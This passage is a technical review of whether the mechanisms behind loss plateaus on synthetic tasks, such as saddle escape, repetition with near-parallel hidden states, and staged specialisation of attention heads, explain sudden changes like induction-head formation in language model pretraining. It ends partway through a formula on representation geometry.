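# Do the causes of loss plateaus on synthetic tasks explain sudden changes in language model pretraining?

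## Plateaus on synthetic tasks and sudden changes in pretraining

A loss plateau is a period of training in which a neural network's error barely falls even though the network has not solved its task. Transformers are the type of network behind current language models. Small ones often plateau on synthetic tasks (simple puzzles that researchers generate by rule) and then solve them within a short span of further training. Large language models also change suddenly during pretraining, the long first phase of training on ordinary text. Some output the same token over and over in the first few hundred updates. Somewhat later, a circuit for continuing repeated text forms within a short period, and individual skills can appear between one saved copy of a model and the next. Researchers have worked out in some detail why small transformers plateau and then improve suddenly on synthetic tasks, but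 it is less clear whether the same causes operate in pretraining.

### How a language model trains

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and training compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows. If the model gave that token probability $p$, its cross-entropy loss at that position is $-\ln p$. The loss of the whole model is the average over many positions:

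$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_{i+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_i)$$

The loss uses the natural logarithm, so its unit is the nat. A model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 nats on that token. The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 50,257 tokens, so a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over them has a loss of about 10.8 nats per token.

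A training step is one update of the model's weights on one batch of sequences. The context length is the number of tokens in each sequence, so each step processes batch size times context length tokens. The seed determines the random initial weights and often the order of the data. Two runs that differ only in their seed can acquire the same skill at different times.

Most of the evidence about change during pretraining comes from checkpoints, which are saved copies of the weights. Much of the research uses Pythia, a family of open models from the non-profit group EleutherAI. Pythia has one checkpoint at initialisation, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000 (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*). This spacing affects how sudden a change looks. Late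 in training, a skill that develops over 900 steps can look like a jump between two neighbouring checkpoints. Checkpoints also can't show how a change happened if it was over before the first one was saved. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, chose Pythia because its checkpoints begin very early. The OLMo models, another open family, had already trained on 4 billion tokens by the earliest checkpoint they considered, which was probably too late to study how induction heads emerge.

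A transformer keeps a hidden state for every position in the sequence, a long list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, and these weights make up its attention pattern. In the standard design, the weights are positive and sum to one, and the head adds a weighted average of information from those positions to the hidden state. Early in training, the pattern is usually close to uniform, so at the hundredth token each position receives about a hundredth of the weight. But many tasks need a sparse pattern, with nearly all the weight on one or two positions.

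### Plateaus, abrupt learning and grokking

Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one head on a task they call the moving-window sum. Given sixteen random numbers between 1 and 16, the network has to output the first number and then the sum of each neighbouring pair, subtracting 17 from any sum of 17 or more. For an input that began 5, 9, 14, the right output would begin 5, 14, 6. The network soon learns to produce the first output, which is just a copy of the first input. The loss then hardly changes between about step 50 and step 150, before dropping rapidly to its optimum. After the drop, the attention pattern is sparse and easy to read, with each output position drawing on the input numbers that go into its sum.

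Abrupt learning means a plateau followed by a rapid fall in loss while the training settings stay the same and the data are always fresh. The settings must stay the same because a scheduled change, such as a change in the size of the updates, can alter the shape of a loss curve by itself. Gopalani, Lubana and Hu, in *Abrupt Learning in Transformers*, found a plateau and a sudden drop with no such change when they trained a transformer to fill in the missing entries of matrices. The data must be fresh to rule out memorisation. In the moving-window experiment, each step used 256 newly drawn sequences, so the network had no fixed training set to memorise, and training loss and test loss were nearly identical.

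Grokking looks similar on a graph but arises in a different setting. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained networks on small fixed datasets. In some runs, performance on examples outside the training set rose from chance to perfect long after the network had overfitted the training examples. A grokking network therefore fits its training data well before it generalises, whereas a network on a plateau still does badly on its training data. Gopalani and Hu distinguish grokking from plateaus by its fixed dataset.

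Pretraining is much closer to the fresh-data case, because most models see their text roughly once. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) points out that comparing training and test accuracy then loses its usual meaning, and adapts the definition of grokking. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) looks for delayed generalisation in grammar. Synthetic tasks also include mixed cases. In *The emergence of sparse attention*, Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025) made some items recur very often in the training data, and accuracy on test data without repetition then sometimes began to rise only late in training.

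The word "emergence" adds further ambiguity because it often refers to a comparison between finished models of different sizes, in which only the larger ones can do a task. These plots usually show performance against total computation, which is roughly model size multiplied by training steps. Zucchet and colleagues note that this makes it unclear whether a jump came from longer training, greater capacity or both. A plateau occurs within a single training run, so an explanation of it does not necessarily apply to differences between models.

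### Induction heads and the prefix-matching score

The best-studied sudden change in pretraining is the formation of induction heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes them as attention heads that complete patterns of the form A B … A with B. For example, if a text mentions "Anna Keller" and later has "Anna" again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Keller" next, assuming each name is a single token.

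Two heads in different layers do this together. In an earlier layer, a head at each position attends to the previous token and adds information about it to the hidden state. The hidden state at "Keller" then encodes that the previous token was "Anna". In a later layer, the induction head at the second "Anna" uses this information to attend to "Keller", the token that followed the first "Anna", and raises the probability that "Keller" comes next.

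A standard head cannot do this alone, because it computes attention from the contents of the two positions it compares. Without the mark, nothing at "Keller" indicates what came before it, so ordinary one-layer transformers do not form induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, including pairs that never occurred together in the training data, so it differs from a memorised table of which words tend to follow which.

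Researchers exploit this generality to detect induction heads. They take a sequence of random tokens, repeat it, and check where each head attends during the repetition. Since the order is random, knowledge of ordinary language is no help. Aoyama and colleagues use a sequence $\mathbf{x}$ of 50 tokens, or fewer if the model's context is short, and show it twice. The prefix-matching score of head $h$ in layer $l$ is

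$$\mathrm{PS}(h,l)=\frac{1}{|\mathbf{x}|}\sum_{i=|\mathbf{x}|+1}^{2|\mathbf{x}|}\alpha^{(h,l)}\big(x_i,\;x_{i-(|\mathbf{x}|-1)}\big)$$

where $\alpha^{(h,l)}(x_i,x_j)$ is the attention that the head gives from position $i$ to position $j$. With the three tokens K R T shown twice, the fourth position holds K again, and the formula picks out position $4-2=2$, which holds R, the token after the earlier K. A head that always puts all its weight on that token scores 1. By simple arithmetic, a head with uniform attention scores about 0.014 when the sequence has 50 tokens.

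Other versions of the test differ in detail. Olsson and colleagues repeat 25 random tokens four times. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) repeats 50 tokens four times and adds up the attention to the matching positions in earlier copies. Both that paper and *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) leave out the most and least frequent 4% of the vocabulary. Scores from different papers are therefore not strictly comparable, but a rise from near zero is easy to recognise in any of them.

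The score measures only where a head attends. Olsson and colleagues also require that the head raise the probability of the token it attends to. In a run that Aoyama and colleagues followed closely, both properties changed abruptly at about the same time, and the model's accuracy on the repeated sequence rose slightly later.

Because of that small lag, the timing of a sudden change depends on the measure. The emergence point is the training step at which a chosen measure first rises or crosses a threshold. Aoyama and colleagues fit straight segments to the prefix-matching score over training and use the first bend as the emergence point. Baherwani and colleagues find the first checkpoint at which the correct token is the model's most likely answer, and place the emergence point midway between that checkpoint and the previous one.

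### Three explanations from synthetic tasks

One explanation for plateaus is that training slows near saddles, which are points where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. *Focus and Dilution* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a one-layer model in which the rest of the network changes first while the attention weights stay tiny. Near a saddle, the attention weights then grow exponentially and attention stops being uniform.

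Gopalani and Hu describe a state of repetition early in training, in which the network repeatedly outputs one token, or very few, and its hidden states at different positions become nearly parallel. The network leaves this state as its attention moves to the correct positions, and it leaves sooner if the experimenters push attention toward them.

Zucchet and colleagues focus on the data. They find that the plateau lasts longer with longer sequences and with more dimensions or a larger vocabulary. It is shorter when the relevant token repeats within a sequence or when certain items repeat across the training set.

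In all of these explanations, the network makes little progress until its attention has found the relevant positions. They differ mainly in whether they explain why attention starts slowly, what the network does during the plateau, or how long the plateau lasts. The length of the plateau is a separate question from how sharply the loss then falls. *Abrupt Learning in Transformers* makes this objection to an earlier proposal that blamed plateaus on the softmax function, which turns an attention head's raw scores into weights. Even if a different function shortens the plateau, the sudden fall in loss still has to be explained.

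### How natural text differs

The moving-window sum task has one rule, and its lowest possible loss can be calculated in advance. A model in pretraining learns spelling, grammar, facts, copying and arithmetic at the same time, and the loss curve averages over all of them. Olsson and colleagues remark that the arrival of a skill such as arithmetic would be microscopic on that curve. A single skill can therefore plateau and then improve suddenly while the total loss keeps falling. To see this, researchers have to measure something narrower, such as the probability of one answer or the loss on one type of token.

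There is also no single correct attention pattern for natural text. For the moving-window sum, Gopalani and Hu could list the input positions that each output needs and measure how much attention fell on them. To predict the word after the second "Anna" in a novel, a model might use the earlier "Anna Keller", the verb of the sentence or the general subject of the chapter, and several heads might contribute. Baherwani and colleagues give this as their reason for switching to synthetic tasks to isolate the effect of context length or sparsity. For a language model, the nearest substitutes for a known correct pattern are a score for one known behaviour, such as prefix matching, or a pattern taken from a later checkpoint that already has the skill.

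### Four tests of a shared mechanism

Many things change at once early in pretraining, so similar curves are weak evidence of a similar cause. Olsson and colleagues faced this problem when they argued that induction heads produce most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets further into a text. They first showed that induction heads and in-context learning develop together, then altered the architecture, and then removed heads from small trained models. The four tests below apply the same approach to the mechanisms from synthetic tasks.

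**Signature.** If the mechanism explains the pretraining event, the event should show the same signs that the mechanism produces on a synthetic task, such as near-uniform attention before the change or nearly parallel hidden states. If checkpoints close enough together to show these signs don't, that is evidence against the explanation. Finding the signs is much weaker evidence for it, since they and the sudden change may both result from something else. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility about their own result. The model may be learning at that point to combine layers in general, with induction heads as only one consequence.

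Changing the supposed cause should change the event. Gopalani and Hu tested this directly by multiplying the attention on the correct positions during training. A factor above one made the loss fall earlier, and a factor below one delayed the fall. Pretraining a large model again for each such experiment is expensive, so researchers often use attention patching, where they run one checkpoint with attention patterns copied from another. If an early checkpoint then succeeds at a task, the lack of those patterns was holding it back. But patching doesn't change training, so it can't show why the patterns took so long to form.

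If plateaus on synthetic tasks and sudden changes in pretraining have the same causes, the same factors should shift their timing in the same direction. For example, if longer sequences lengthen the plateau on a synthetic task, longer contexts should delay the corresponding change in pretraining. But longer contexts also put more tokens into each step (unless the batch shrinks) and more repeated word pairs into each sequence, so the comparison needs care. A change may also come earlier when measured in steps but later when measured in tokens.

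If a synthetic-task explanation of a sudden change in pretraining is right, it should be possible to forecast the change from quantities known beforehand. Zucchet and colleagues observe that researchers can usually derive measures of hidden progress only after the ability has emerged, which makes these measures poor warnings. A formula fitted to earlier runs may correctly predict when the change will happen without identifying its cause. A successful forecast therefore supports the synthetic-task explanation only if it relies on the quantities in that explanation, such as sequence length or the amount of repetition in the data.

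## Why attention can stay near uniform: the saddle account

The saddle explanation for plateaus starts from a simple fact about gradient descent. If two weights affect the output only through their product, neither can learn quickly while the other is small. A model with just two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows this. Suppose that it outputs $ab$ and that the right answer is 1, so the loss is

$$L=\tfrac12(1-ab)^2$$

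Theorists usually study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps and continuous time. Each weight then changes at a rate equal to minus its gradient:

$$\dot a=b\,(1-ab),\qquad \dot b=a\,(1-ab)$$

The weight $a$ changes at a rate proportional to $b$, and $b$ changes at a rate proportional to $a$. When both are zero, neither changes, even though the loss is 0.5 and could be 0. This point is a saddle because raising both weights together lowers the loss, while moving them in opposite directions raises it.

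Suppose both weights start at the same small value $\varepsilon$. They stay equal, and as long as their product is far below 1, each grows at a rate roughly equal to its own size, so $w(t)\approx\varepsilon e^{t}$. The weights become large after about $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ units of time, which is 4.6 for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 9.2 for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. The loss changes little during most of this growth. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the weights are ten times larger by time 2.3, but the loss has only fallen from 0.50 to 0.49. Between times 3.6 and 5.6, it falls from 0.39 to 0.007. A model with a single weight $a$ and the loss $\tfrac12(1-a)^2$ has no plateau, because it learns fastest at the start.

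A third factor makes the wait much longer. With the loss $\tfrac12(1-abc)^2$ and equal starting weights $\varepsilon$, each weight $w$ at first grows at the rate $w^2$, and escape takes about $1/\varepsilon$ units of time. That is 100 units for $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 10,000 for $\varepsilon=0.0001$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the weights have only reached 0.1 after 90 units, so their product is 0.001. The main fall in the loss still takes about two units, as it does with two factors, so it looks far more abrupt on a graph of the whole, longer run.

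Any circuit whose parts are useless on their own behaves similarly. Improving one part lowers the loss only to the extent that the others already work, so the gradient on each part is small while the others are weak. For example, an induction head relies on an earlier head to record, at each token's position, which token came before it. If no later head uses that record, improving it doesn't lower the loss.

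The parts of a single attention head also depend on each other. The head computes a query at the current position and a key at every position it can attend to, and the raw attention score is the dot product of the two. If the keys are near zero, changing the queries barely changes the scores. The head also computes a value at each position, the information it passes on. If the values carry nothing useful yet, attending to the right positions barely helps.

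### Escape times in deeper networks

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that these waiting times carry over from single numbers to whole layers. Their networks are fully connected, with smooth activation functions, and they train by gradient flow on squared error. The first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$, and the remaining layers start at ordinary size. Up to a constant factor, the time needed to leave the saddle is

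$$\tau\;\propto\;\frac{1}{\Gamma}\times\begin{cases}1 & r=1\\ \ln(1/\varepsilon) & r=2\\ \varepsilon^{-(r-2)} & r\ge 3\end{cases}\qquad\text{with }\;\Gamma=\lVert\mathbb{E}[yx]\rVert$$

Here $x$ is the input and $y$ the target, so $\Gamma$ measures how strongly the two correlate. A stronger correlation shortens the escape time proportionally. Width, total depth and activation function affect only the constant. Rawal and DeWeese checked the formula by setting the constant from one simulation and predicting the escape times of the others. The predictions were close, including for networks trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10 and under ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

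The exponent depends only on the number of layers that start small. A network with fifty layers, only one of which starts small, has no long wait of this kind, while the wait in a network with four small layers is about $1/\varepsilon^2$. The theorem also requires $\Gamma$ to be above zero, and many tasks that need attention may not meet this condition, because no input predicts the answer by itself. The theorem does not produce a series of plateaus either. When the target combines several features and the network has a single output, all the features leave the saddle together.

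### A solvable case with attention

The theorem does not cover attention, but *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) solves a simplified case with attention. Each training sequence contains pairs $(x_n,y_n)$, where $y_n$ is a linear function of $x_n$, followed by a new input $x_q$. The function changes between sequences, so the model has to infer it from the pairs. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the raw scores as weights.

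In one version of the model, each head stores its query and key weights as a single combined matrix $U_i$. The prediction is then

$$\hat y_q=\sum_i v_i\,\beta^{\top}U_i\,x_q,\qquad \beta=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}y_n x_n$$

where $v_i$ is the value weight of head $i$ and $N$ is the number of pairs. Each term multiplies two trainable quantities, $v_i$ and $U_i$, just as the toy model multiplies $a$ and $b$. Training can come to rest either at zero, which is unstable, or at the best solution. From small initial weights, the loss stays on a plateau for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over their size, and then drops once.

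Transformers in practice keep query and key weights separate. In the simplest such model, each head has one key vector and one query vector, so the prediction multiplies three trainable quantities. Zhang and colleagues find that this separation raises the number of points where training can stall from two to $2^D$, where $D$ is the number of input dimensions. In their simulations with four dimensions and four heads, the loss fell in four abrupt steps with plateaus between them. At each step, the key weights of one head lined up with a new direction in the input data. The directions were learned in order of how much the inputs varied along them. On the plateaus, the model performed linear regression using only the directions it had already learned.

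With enough heads, the two versions can compute the same functions, but one has a single sudden drop in loss during training and the other has several, separated by plateaus. So the number of sudden drops depends partly on how the model stores its weights. Zhang and colleagues report the same contrast when they restore the softmax.

### Why query and key weights move last

When query and key weights are near zero, the attention scores are nearly equal, so the softmax makes attention nearly uniform. Chen and colleagues explain why training can leave the weights in this state for a while. In their data, the next token repeats the current one with probability $\lambda$ and is otherwise drawn from fixed frequencies, with one token much more common than the rest. All weights start near zero, where the gradient initially pushes the embedding, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output weights,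 but not the attention scores.

The embedding and output weights grow until the model predicts every token at its overall frequency, whatever the context. They have nothing more to gain at this point, which is a saddle of the full model. Chen and colleagues replace the training equations near it with their linear approximation. For small query weights $W_Q$ and key weights $W_K$, this gives

$$\dot W_Q=c\,\alpha\alpha^{\top}W_K,\qquad \dot W_K=c\,\alpha\alpha^{\top}W_Q$$

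where $\alpha$ is the direction in which the embeddings have already grown. Along $\alpha$, these are the equations of the two-weight model near zero, multiplied by a rate $c$. Queries and keys therefore grow exponentially, each driven by the other. The rate is proportional to $\lambda$, so the less the current token helps with prediction, the longer attention stays near uniform. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* (2025) analyses a closely related case. *From Condensation to Rank Collapse* uses the name "key-query stunting" for the period in which these weights stay small, which lasts until their size passes a critical scale.

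When attention leaves the uniform state, it first moves towards the most frequent token in the sequence, even though the next token depends only on the current one. In one experiment, attention from all tokens to the most frequent one increased between steps 350 and 550. The embeddings of the frequent token and of the others then moved in opposite directions, which weakened this attention.

After that the model has to tell the rarer tokens apart. If they are all equally common, the theory predicts another point where training stalls. Small differences in frequency let it escape, at a speed proportional to the size of the differences. In the experiments, the cycle of focus and dilution repeated as the model learned more tokens.

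### Heads that learn the same pattern first

The plateaus described so far come from weights that start near zero or directions that haven't begun to grow. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, find another cause in models with several heads. They trained single-block transformers with three heads on sequences where each token depended on the previous twelve. These twelve were divided into three groups of four, and the most recent group had the most influence.

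Attention was uniform at the start. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most recent group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head attended to a different group. The predictions changed in the same order. Yüksel and colleagues also trained models that received only the last four, eight or twelve tokens. The full model's predictions first came close to those of the four-token model, then the eight-token model, and finally the twelve-token model.

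Heads that start out nearly identical receive nearly identical gradients, so they learn the same thing. The analysis covers a simplified regression version of the task, in which the differences between heads grow at most exponentially, so the more alike the heads are at the start, the longer they can stay alike. In a simplified transformer whose value weights started at zero, smaller initial attention weights slowed learning. When the attention weights also started at exactly zero, the heads never diverged, and the model learned only the most important pattern. Normally one head eventually diverges from the others. While it still gives some attention to its old positions, the other heads' value weights adjust to cancel the unwanted part of its output.

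During these later plateaus, attention is already sparse, but several heads duplicate the same pattern. Only some saddles therefore have near-uniform attention, and a checkpoint with sharp attention patterns could still be near a saddle.

The number of stages depends on how much the groups differ in importance. When all three groups were equally important, the model learned one pattern and then the other two together, so there were two stages. Less training data also reduced the number of stages. With 600 training samples, the model gave most weight to the first two groups and little to the third.

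### How far the assumptions carry over to pretraining

The proofs assume tiny initial weights, infinitely small steps and simplified attention, none of which matches how developers train large language models. Developers normally choose initial weights large enough for signals to keep roughly the same strength from layer to layer. Such a network has no layers that start small in Rawal and DeWeese's sense, so their formula doesn't predict a long plateau. But staged learning may depend less on tiny weights than the proofs do. Yüksel and colleagues kept their main architecture close to standard practice, and it still started with uniform attention and learned in stages. The stages also remained when they removed layer normalisation and residual connections, which help to stabilise deep networks.

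A more serious gap is that most pretraining uses Adam or a close relative, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the two-weight model without noise, both weights would then grow by about the same amount at every step, however small their gradients were. Starting from 0.0001 would take hardly longer than starting from 0.01, and the logarithmic dependence on the initial weights would disappear. Real gradients, however, are computed from one batch of text at a time and vary randomly. If this noise is larger than the average gradient, Adam divides by the size of the noise, so a small average gradient still produces slow growth. A plateau could therefore survive under Adam, but its length would depend on the noise, which gradient flow leaves out, as well as on the initial weights.

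*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) shows that a linear-attention model learns all its heads at the same time under an idealised version of Muon, a newer optimiser that evens out the size of a weight matrix's update across its directions. The staircase that Zhang and colleagues found therefore depends on gradient descent as well as on the task and architecture. Yüksel and colleagues, however, report that the heads in their model first converged on one pattern and later separated under every optimiser they tried. The two results don't conflict, because the attention models and tasks differ, but they rule out a general claim that every optimiser removes the stages or that none does.

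Learning-rate warmup further complicates the timing, because developers commonly start with very small updates and increase their size over the first part of training. In the two-weight model, the exponent in the growth formula depends on the sum of the learning rates so far. If the learning rate rises linearly, the exponent grows with the square of the number of steps. The escape then comes later than it would at the full learning rate, and it looks more sudden when loss is plotted against steps. A sudden change during warmup also doesn't meet the requirement that training settings stay the same, so it is weaker evidence of abrupt learning.

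Natural text also differs from Chen and colleagues' random process, which depends only on the current token. Their model has one layer and one head, and they say the theory does not yet capture interactions between layers, multiple heads or layer normalisation.

### Loss-landscape measurements in small language models

The most direct measurements of a language model's loss landscape during training come from Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer with about 3 million parameters on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. The model had attention layers without the usual feed-forward layers between them. At many checkpoints they estimated the local learning coefficient, which measures how many ways there are to change the weights slightly without raising the loss.

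To define it, let $V(u)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within $u$ of a local minimum. As $u$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(u)\approx k\,u^{\lambda}\,\big(\ln(1/u)\big)^{m-1}$$

where $k$ is a constant, $m$ is a whole number that describes the shape of the minimum, and the exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient. (It is unrelated to the repetition probability above.) If the loss curves upwards like a bowl in all $d$ directions, $\lambda=d/2$. A weight that has no effect on the loss lowers the coefficient by one half. A weight for which the loss rises with the fourth power, so that it is very flat near the minimum, contributes only a quarter. A lower coefficient therefore means a flatter landscape and, in this sense, a simpler model.

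Hoogland and colleagues estimated it by letting the weights wander randomly around each checkpoint, pulled both towards low loss and back towards where they started. The less the loss rose on average, the lower the estimate. They then divided training at the points where the coefficient briefly stopped changing and looked for other changes in each stage:

| Training steps | What the language model acquired |
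|---|---|
| 0–900 | Predictions based on the current token alone |
| 900–6,500 | Common sequences of three and four tokens; use of position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads and better use of earlier context |

At the end of the first stage, the model's predictions were only 0.3 nats worse than the best possible match to the statistics of token pairs. A fifth stage followed, but the researchers found no significant change in it. Runs with other seeds divided into similar stages.

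Part of this fits the saddle account. The model used simple statistics before more complex ones, much as the idealised models pass from one partial solution to the next. During the second stage, before attention patterns or outputs measurably changed, the heads that later formed the induction circuit also began to write to and read from a shared part of the hidden state. This resembles how the two weights grow before the loss falls.

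The third stage fits the saddle account poorly. The coefficient fell while the previous-token heads formed, so the model became simpler by this measure. In the standard theory of saddle-to-saddle movement, which comes from deep linear networks, each step adds complexity. Hoogland and colleagues point out that existing theories of how networks develop don't account for such a decrease.

Their own method comes from singular learning theory, which offers a different reason for sudden change. In Bayesian inference, the preferred region of weight space is roughly the one with the lowest value of

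$$n\,\ell+\lambda\ln n$$

where $n$ is the number of data points and $\ell$ is the average loss. With little data, a simple region can win despite a higher loss. As $n$ grows, the loss term counts for more, and the preference can switch abruptly to a more complex region that fits better. No saddle has to slow anything down for this to happen. But gradient-based training is not Bayesian inference, and how far the comparison holds is an open question. Despite the word "drives" in their title, Hoogland and colleagues leave it to future work to establish whether changes in the landscape cause changes in the model.

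The coefficient can't identify a saddle either, because it doesn't measure whether the gradient is near zero or whether the loss falls in some direction. It is strictly defined only at local minima, but the researchers applied their estimator throughout training because it gave stable results when they kept the weights close to each checkpoint. The stage boundaries are points where the coefficient briefly stops changing, and the loss doesn't have to plateau there.

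Chen and colleagues come closer to testing the saddle theory on natural language. They trained their one-layer model on WikiText, which consists of Wikipedia articles, and on TinyStories, which consists of simple short stories. On WikiText, they followed the attention of the token "continue" in a short test sequence. It first spread out, then settled on the very frequent whitespace token, spread out again and finally settled on "continue" itself. The embeddings of several less frequent tokens also shrank for a time, as the theory predicts. The predicted behaviour therefore appears on real text as well as artificial data, but in the same simplified architecture that the theory describes. The experiment tracked attention and embeddings, and the match between their changes and the theory does not prove that the model passed a saddle.

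The evidence from natural language is therefore consistent with saddles but does not demonstrate one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, similarly describes the link between the specialisation of attention heads and movement from saddle to saddle as "not yet fully established in realistic transformers".

Showing directly that a plateau is due to a saddle would require a checkpoint on the plateau where the gradient, averaged over many batches, is close to zero, a direction in which the loss falls, and evidence that training later left along that direction. Researchers usually search for such a direction by looking for negative curvature. This can miss a saddle produced by three or more small factors because, as Rawal and DeWeese note, the loss there need not curve downwards in any direction.

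## Repetition and near-identical hidden states in the first few hundred steps

The saddle account explains why attention weights can stay small for a long time, but not what the network outputs in the meantime. Gopalani and Hu studied this period in a small network they trained on the moving-window sum, the task of adding neighbouring numbers and subtracting 17 where needed. They found repeated tokens and nearly parallel hidden states. Both also appear very early in the pretraining of large language models, which raises the question of whether the cause is the same.

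### Repetition on the moving-window sum

If the inputs begin 3, 16, 8, 8, 2, the correct outputs begin 3, 2, 7, 16, 10. A network with a repetition bias might output 3, 5, 5, 5, 5 instead. Gopalani and Hu measure this bias by $\rho$, the share of neighbouring output pairs in which both tokens match.

In the repetitive example, three of the four neighbouring pairs match, so $\rho=0.75$. Correct answers rarely contain matching neighbours, because two neighbouring sums are equal only when the number entering the window equals the number leaving it. Their average $\rho$ works out to about 0.06.

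The second measure compares the hidden states $\mathbf h_i$ and $\mathbf h_j$ at two output positions, just before the layer that turns them into predictions:

$$\mathrm{COS}_{i,j}=\frac{\langle \mathbf h_i,\mathbf h_j\rangle}{\lVert\mathbf h_i\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf h_j\rVert}$$

This cosine similarity is 1 for two states that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. In representation collapse, the average similarity over pairs of positions is close to 1. The average excludes the first output position, which the network soon learns to predict correctly.

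The network has one attention head followed by one feed-forward layer, and it trains with Adam at a constant learning rate. Its attention is linear, so softmax can't be causing its plateau. Gopalani and Hu found the same repetition and collapse with softmax attention, and a longer plateau. The repetition and collapse also appeared in networks with up to six layers or several heads, and with plain stochastic gradient descent.

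Neither repetition nor near-identical hidden states are present at the start. Within about 50 steps, $\rho$ rises to about 0.8 and the average cosine similarity to about 0.95. During the plateau, the share of attention on the correct positions grows, and repetition and similarity both decline, before the loss drops. Over the whole run, this share rises from near 0 to near 0.8, much more gradually than the loss falls.

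The task helps explain how attention can improve without a visible gain. Each output after the first depends on two inputs, and finding just one rules out only one of the 17 possible answers, which lowers the best achievable loss from 2.83 to 2.77 nats. The network also has to learn addition modulo 17 before it can use both inputs.

### Changing the attention during training

When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions during training, repetition and similarity changed along with the length of the plateau. When they used a factor of 10 from the first step, the average cosine similarity peaked only briefly, at about 0.6. When they introduced the same factor at step 25, 50 or 75, similarity dropped immediately and repetition declined. With a factor of 0.5 or 0.2, the network stayed in the repetitive state for much longer.

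This is good evidence that attention controls the length of the plateau on this task, but which property of attention matters is less clear. In linear attention the weights don't have to sum to one, so a factor of ten both directs the head to the right inputs and increases how much information it passes on.

A second experiment avoids this problem. Gopalani and Hu took weights from a fully trained network, held them fixed, and trained the remaining parts again from random values:

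| Weights taken from the trained network | Result of retraining the rest |
|---|---|
| Embeddings, queries and keys | No significant plateau; cosine similarity up to about 0.45 |
| Embeddings and all attention weights | Slightly faster still; cosine similarity up to about 0.15 |
| Feed-forward layer | Plateau, repetition and collapse remain |
| Embeddings and output layer | Plateau, repetition and collapse remain |

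The feed-forward and output layers learn quickly once the attention pattern is right. A trained feed-forward layer helps little, however, while attention still has to find the inputs. The difference between the first two rows suggests that a head's value and output weights, which determine what it passes on, also contribute to the collapse.

The collapse arises in the attention layer. The hidden states at different positions remain distinct and keep roughly the same length until this layer, after which they are nearly parallel and much longer. Because the layer adds its output to the existing state, it must be adding a large and nearly identical vector at every position.

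### Repetition and plateaus can come apart

To test whether the network only exaggerates repetitions in its training data, Gopalani and Hu trained it on prefix sums, where each output is the sum of all inputs so far, again subtracting multiples of 17. No input is 0 or 17, so two neighbouring outputs are never equal. The network did not learn to repeat a token many times in a row, but its outputs still contained only a few distinct tokens, and the average cosine similarity reached 0.8. This kind of collapse therefore does not require repetition in the data, although the data affect its form.

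In another task, the right answer is the first input repeated sixteen times. A single training step raised the average cosine similarity between hidden states to about 0.5, and the loss had no noticeable plateau. The network repeated one token at nearly every position before it had learned which token to repeat. Gopalani and Hu suggest that networks are biased towards repetition because repetitive sequences are easier to learn. Parallel hidden states are part of the correct solution here, so they don't by themselves mean that a network is stuck.

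A network can also remain on a plateau after repetition has declined. On a task that requires rearranging sixteen tokens in a given order, repetition had declined by step 100. The network then learned to output the right tokens in the wrong order, a partial solution that Gopalani and Hu place within the plateau. Repetition and collapse were weaker on simple copying and reversing tasks, where the plateau is very short.

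Repetitive outputs and parallel hidden states often accompany a plateau, but given these cases, finding them in an early checkpoint of a language model does not establish that its loss has stopped falling.

### Early checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2

Gopalani and Hu looked for the same signs in four Pythia models, with 14 million, 1 billion, 1.4 billion and 2.8 billion parameters. They had each checkpoint generate eight tokens in response to each of 100 school science questions from ARC-Easy, then compared the last-layer hidden states for those tokens. The average cosine similarity was between 0.4 and 0.65 before training and rose above 0.9 within a few steps in all four models. When the models always generated the most likely token, many answers were a single token repeated, such as a line break. Similarity rose in much the same way with random sampling.

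In OLMo-2 7B, the average similarity between hidden states fell from about 0.93 at step 150, the earliest checkpoint available, to about 0.43 at step 600, the next checkpoint.

The repetition and near-identical hidden states seen on synthetic plateaus therefore also appear in real pretraining, in models of very different sizes. But Gopalani and Hu did not alter attention in Pythia or OLMo-2, so their evidence that attention causes the collapse comes only from small networks. Attention patching on Pythia doesn't fill this gap because it concerns single skills. Gopalani and Hu also did not show that the language models' loss had plateaued at the time.

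Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, found an early collapse in the same model families with a different measure. They took the hidden state at the last token of many separate texts and calculated how many directions the variation between texts occupied. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along direction $i$, this effective number of directions is

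$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

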